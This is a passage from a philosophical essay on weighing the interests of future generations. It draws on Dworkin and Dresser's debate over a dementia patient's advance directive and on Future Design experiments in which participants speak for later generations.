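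One natural choice is to give more weight to selves that are closer to the present one in memory and character. Suppose we apply this to generations, and a change to group households leaves the present generation 30 points worse off and each of the next ten generations 20 points better off, by their own values. If all generations count equally, the change produces a net gain of 170 points. If each generation counts half as much as the one before it, the later gains add up to about 20 points, which leaves a net loss of about 10. The gains and losses balance when each generation counts about 60% as much as the one before.

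As with Bob's two selves, arithmetic can't determine the weights, and this is where the analogy with one person is weakest. A woman who gives less weight to her distant future self may only be imprudent, but a generation that gives less weight to people in the distant future because they are unlike it disadvantages strangers who had no say.

When someone with dementia has left written instructions, doctors and families have to choose between the person's past and present selves. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a real 55-year-old patient with Alzheimer's disease. Andrew Firlik, a medical student who visited her, said she seemed to be one of the happiest people he had ever met. She liked her peanut-butter sandwiches, painted the same picture day after day, and read mysteries without seeming to follow the plot. Dworkin asked what doctors should do if Margo caught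 pneumonia and had, years earlier, signed a document refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness she might get after developing dementia.

Dworkin concluded that doctors should respect the document and not treat Margo. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich, from critical interests, which concern whether one's life as a whole is going as it should. For example, someone may have a critical interest in avoiding years of dementia because she thinks they would spoil the life she has tried to lead. Margo can still enjoy things, but Dworkin thought she could no longer form a view of her life as a whole, so the only such view was the one she had formed earlier.

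Rebecca Dresser disagreed with Dworkin in a 1995 article, doubting that most people care as much as he supposed about giving their lives a coherent story. People who sign such documents may know very little about what dementia will be like, and once they have it, they can't use what they have learned to change their instructions. Above all, the patient doctors would leave untreated is a contented woman who may not understand why anyone would want her to die.

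Dresser's point about ignorance applies to a panel, whose members know as little about merging as healthy people knew about dialysis. Dworkin sided with the earlier self only because he thought the later self had lost the capacity to judge her life. The people of 2300 presumably have that capacity, and if they do, his reasoning gives them authority over their own lives. It supports the panel only in cases like a world of blissful, incapable descendants. The panellists also differ from Margo's earlier self in that she was deciding about her own life.

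### People who speak for the future

Some researchers have tried to represent future people by asking a living person to play their part. Tatsuyoshi Saijo and colleagues developed this approach in Japan and called it Future Design. *Future design* (Saijo, 2025) reviews a decade of results.

Kamijo and colleagues published the first experiment in 2017. They arranged Japanese students in chains of five "generations" of three people each. Each group talked for up to ten minutes and chose how much money to take. The first group could take 3,600 or 2,700 yen. If it took the larger sum, both of the next group's options fell by 900 yen, and if it took the smaller, they stayed the same. Of the ordinary groups, 28% took the smaller sum, compared with 60% of groups in which one member had to speak for those who came later. The spokesperson was paid from the group's winnings like everyone else, and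 so had no financial reason to be sincere.

The other members of those groups changed too, with about 54% ending up in favour of the smaller sum, compared with 28% of people in the ordinary groups. The result is less certain than it looks, because the 60 groups belonged to only twelve chains and each group could see what earlier groups in its chain had chosen.

Later trials have had mixed results. In *Intergenerational sustainability dilemma and the degree of capitalism in societies*, Shahrier, Kotani and Saijo (2017) ran the game with members of the public in Bangladesh. According to Saijo, having a spokesperson made no difference in Dhaka. In *Intergenerational sustainability dilemma and a potential solution*, the same researchers introduced a version in which everybody first imagined being the next generation and said what they would want the present group to choose, then chose as themselves.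 This raised the share of sustainable choices to over 80%.

Shahen, Kotani and Saijo (2021), in *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*, tried the same switch to future generations' perspective with people deciding alone and found a smaller effect. Researchers in Nepal published and kept the reasons for each choice for later generations to read, instead of using a spokesperson.

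| Trial | Sustainable choices without the method | Sustainable choices with it |
|---|---|---|
| **Japanese students, one spokesperson** | 28% | 60% |
| **Dhaka residents, one spokesperson** | About 30% | About 30% |
| **Bangladesh, everyone switches roles** | About 30% | Over 80% |
| **People deciding alone, switching roles** | 33.7% | 44.5% |
| **Nepal, reasons kept for later generations** | 64% | 85% |

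The 11-point gap among people deciding alone probably understates the effect, because only a third of those who switched roles had scored as generous on a separate test, compared with 55% of the others. After adjusting for this and other differences, Shahen and colleagues estimate the effect at about 16 points.

The method has also influenced opinions about real policies, though not always. Kuo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax*, surveyed people in Taiwan and found that imagining future generations raised the probability of choosing a carbon tax by 11%. They also cite a study in which the same exercise did not make people more willing to donate to environmental organisations. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave 1,654 American parents either a factual report on climate change or an AI-written letter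 from the future, in some cases written as if by the parent's own child. The letters made parents feel more concern for future generations, but had no detectable effect on their support for climate policies or their donations to an environmental charity.

Nearly all these studies concern how much people will give up for those who come later. They don't test whether a spokesperson understands what later people value, because everybody in the game knows that the next group wants more yen. Someone who speaks for people in 2300 about group households has to represent values she may find baffling. A Roman asked to speak for us might have argued sincerely for saving grain and timber, but also assumed that we would want larger amphitheatres.

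A project in the Japanese town of Yahaba gives some idea of what spokespeople do when future people's wishes aren't fixed in advance. In 2015 the town began planning for 2060. Some residents discussed the future as themselves and worried about problems such as a shortage of nursing homes. Others put on festival coats and imagined that they had travelled to 2060 without getting older. Saijo reports that this second group was much more creative. For example, it proposed turning a local mountain into a nature park in honour of Kenji Miyazawa, an author the mountain had inspired. The proposal may be excellent, but it expresses an affection the residents already had, and they learned nothing from the exercise about what people in 2060 would love instead.

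Saijo says Future Design tries to change people's preferences so that they take satisfaction in the happiness of later generations, whereas the usual economic approach takes preferences as given and looks for rules that suit them. He doesn't claim that participants discover future people's values. Changing preferences in this way looks like an acceptable way to influence adults by Carlsmith's standards, provided they know its purpose and are free to leave. But a successful session changes what present people care about, and they are still the ones voting in any vote that follows.

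Saijo also reports that when separate groups argued for the present and the future, they often reached deadlock, while people who took each role in turn found it easier to reconcile the two. Those people may have understood both sides better. Alternatively, each person may have been supplying the values for both sides, in which case the deadlock more accurately reflected a real disagreement between generations.

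Researchers could test this with living people by asking residents of one society to speak for a society with very different customs, perhaps one where grandparents or neighbours raise most children, and then asking its members what they want. If the spokespeople kept trying to remove children from arrangements that the members valued, that would suggest they were speaking for themselves. Some spokespeople could first read interviews with the members. If the interviews made them much more accurate, a panel judging a forecast of 2300 would have reason to want one that included the inhabitants' own accounts of their lives and explained how they came to hold their opinions.
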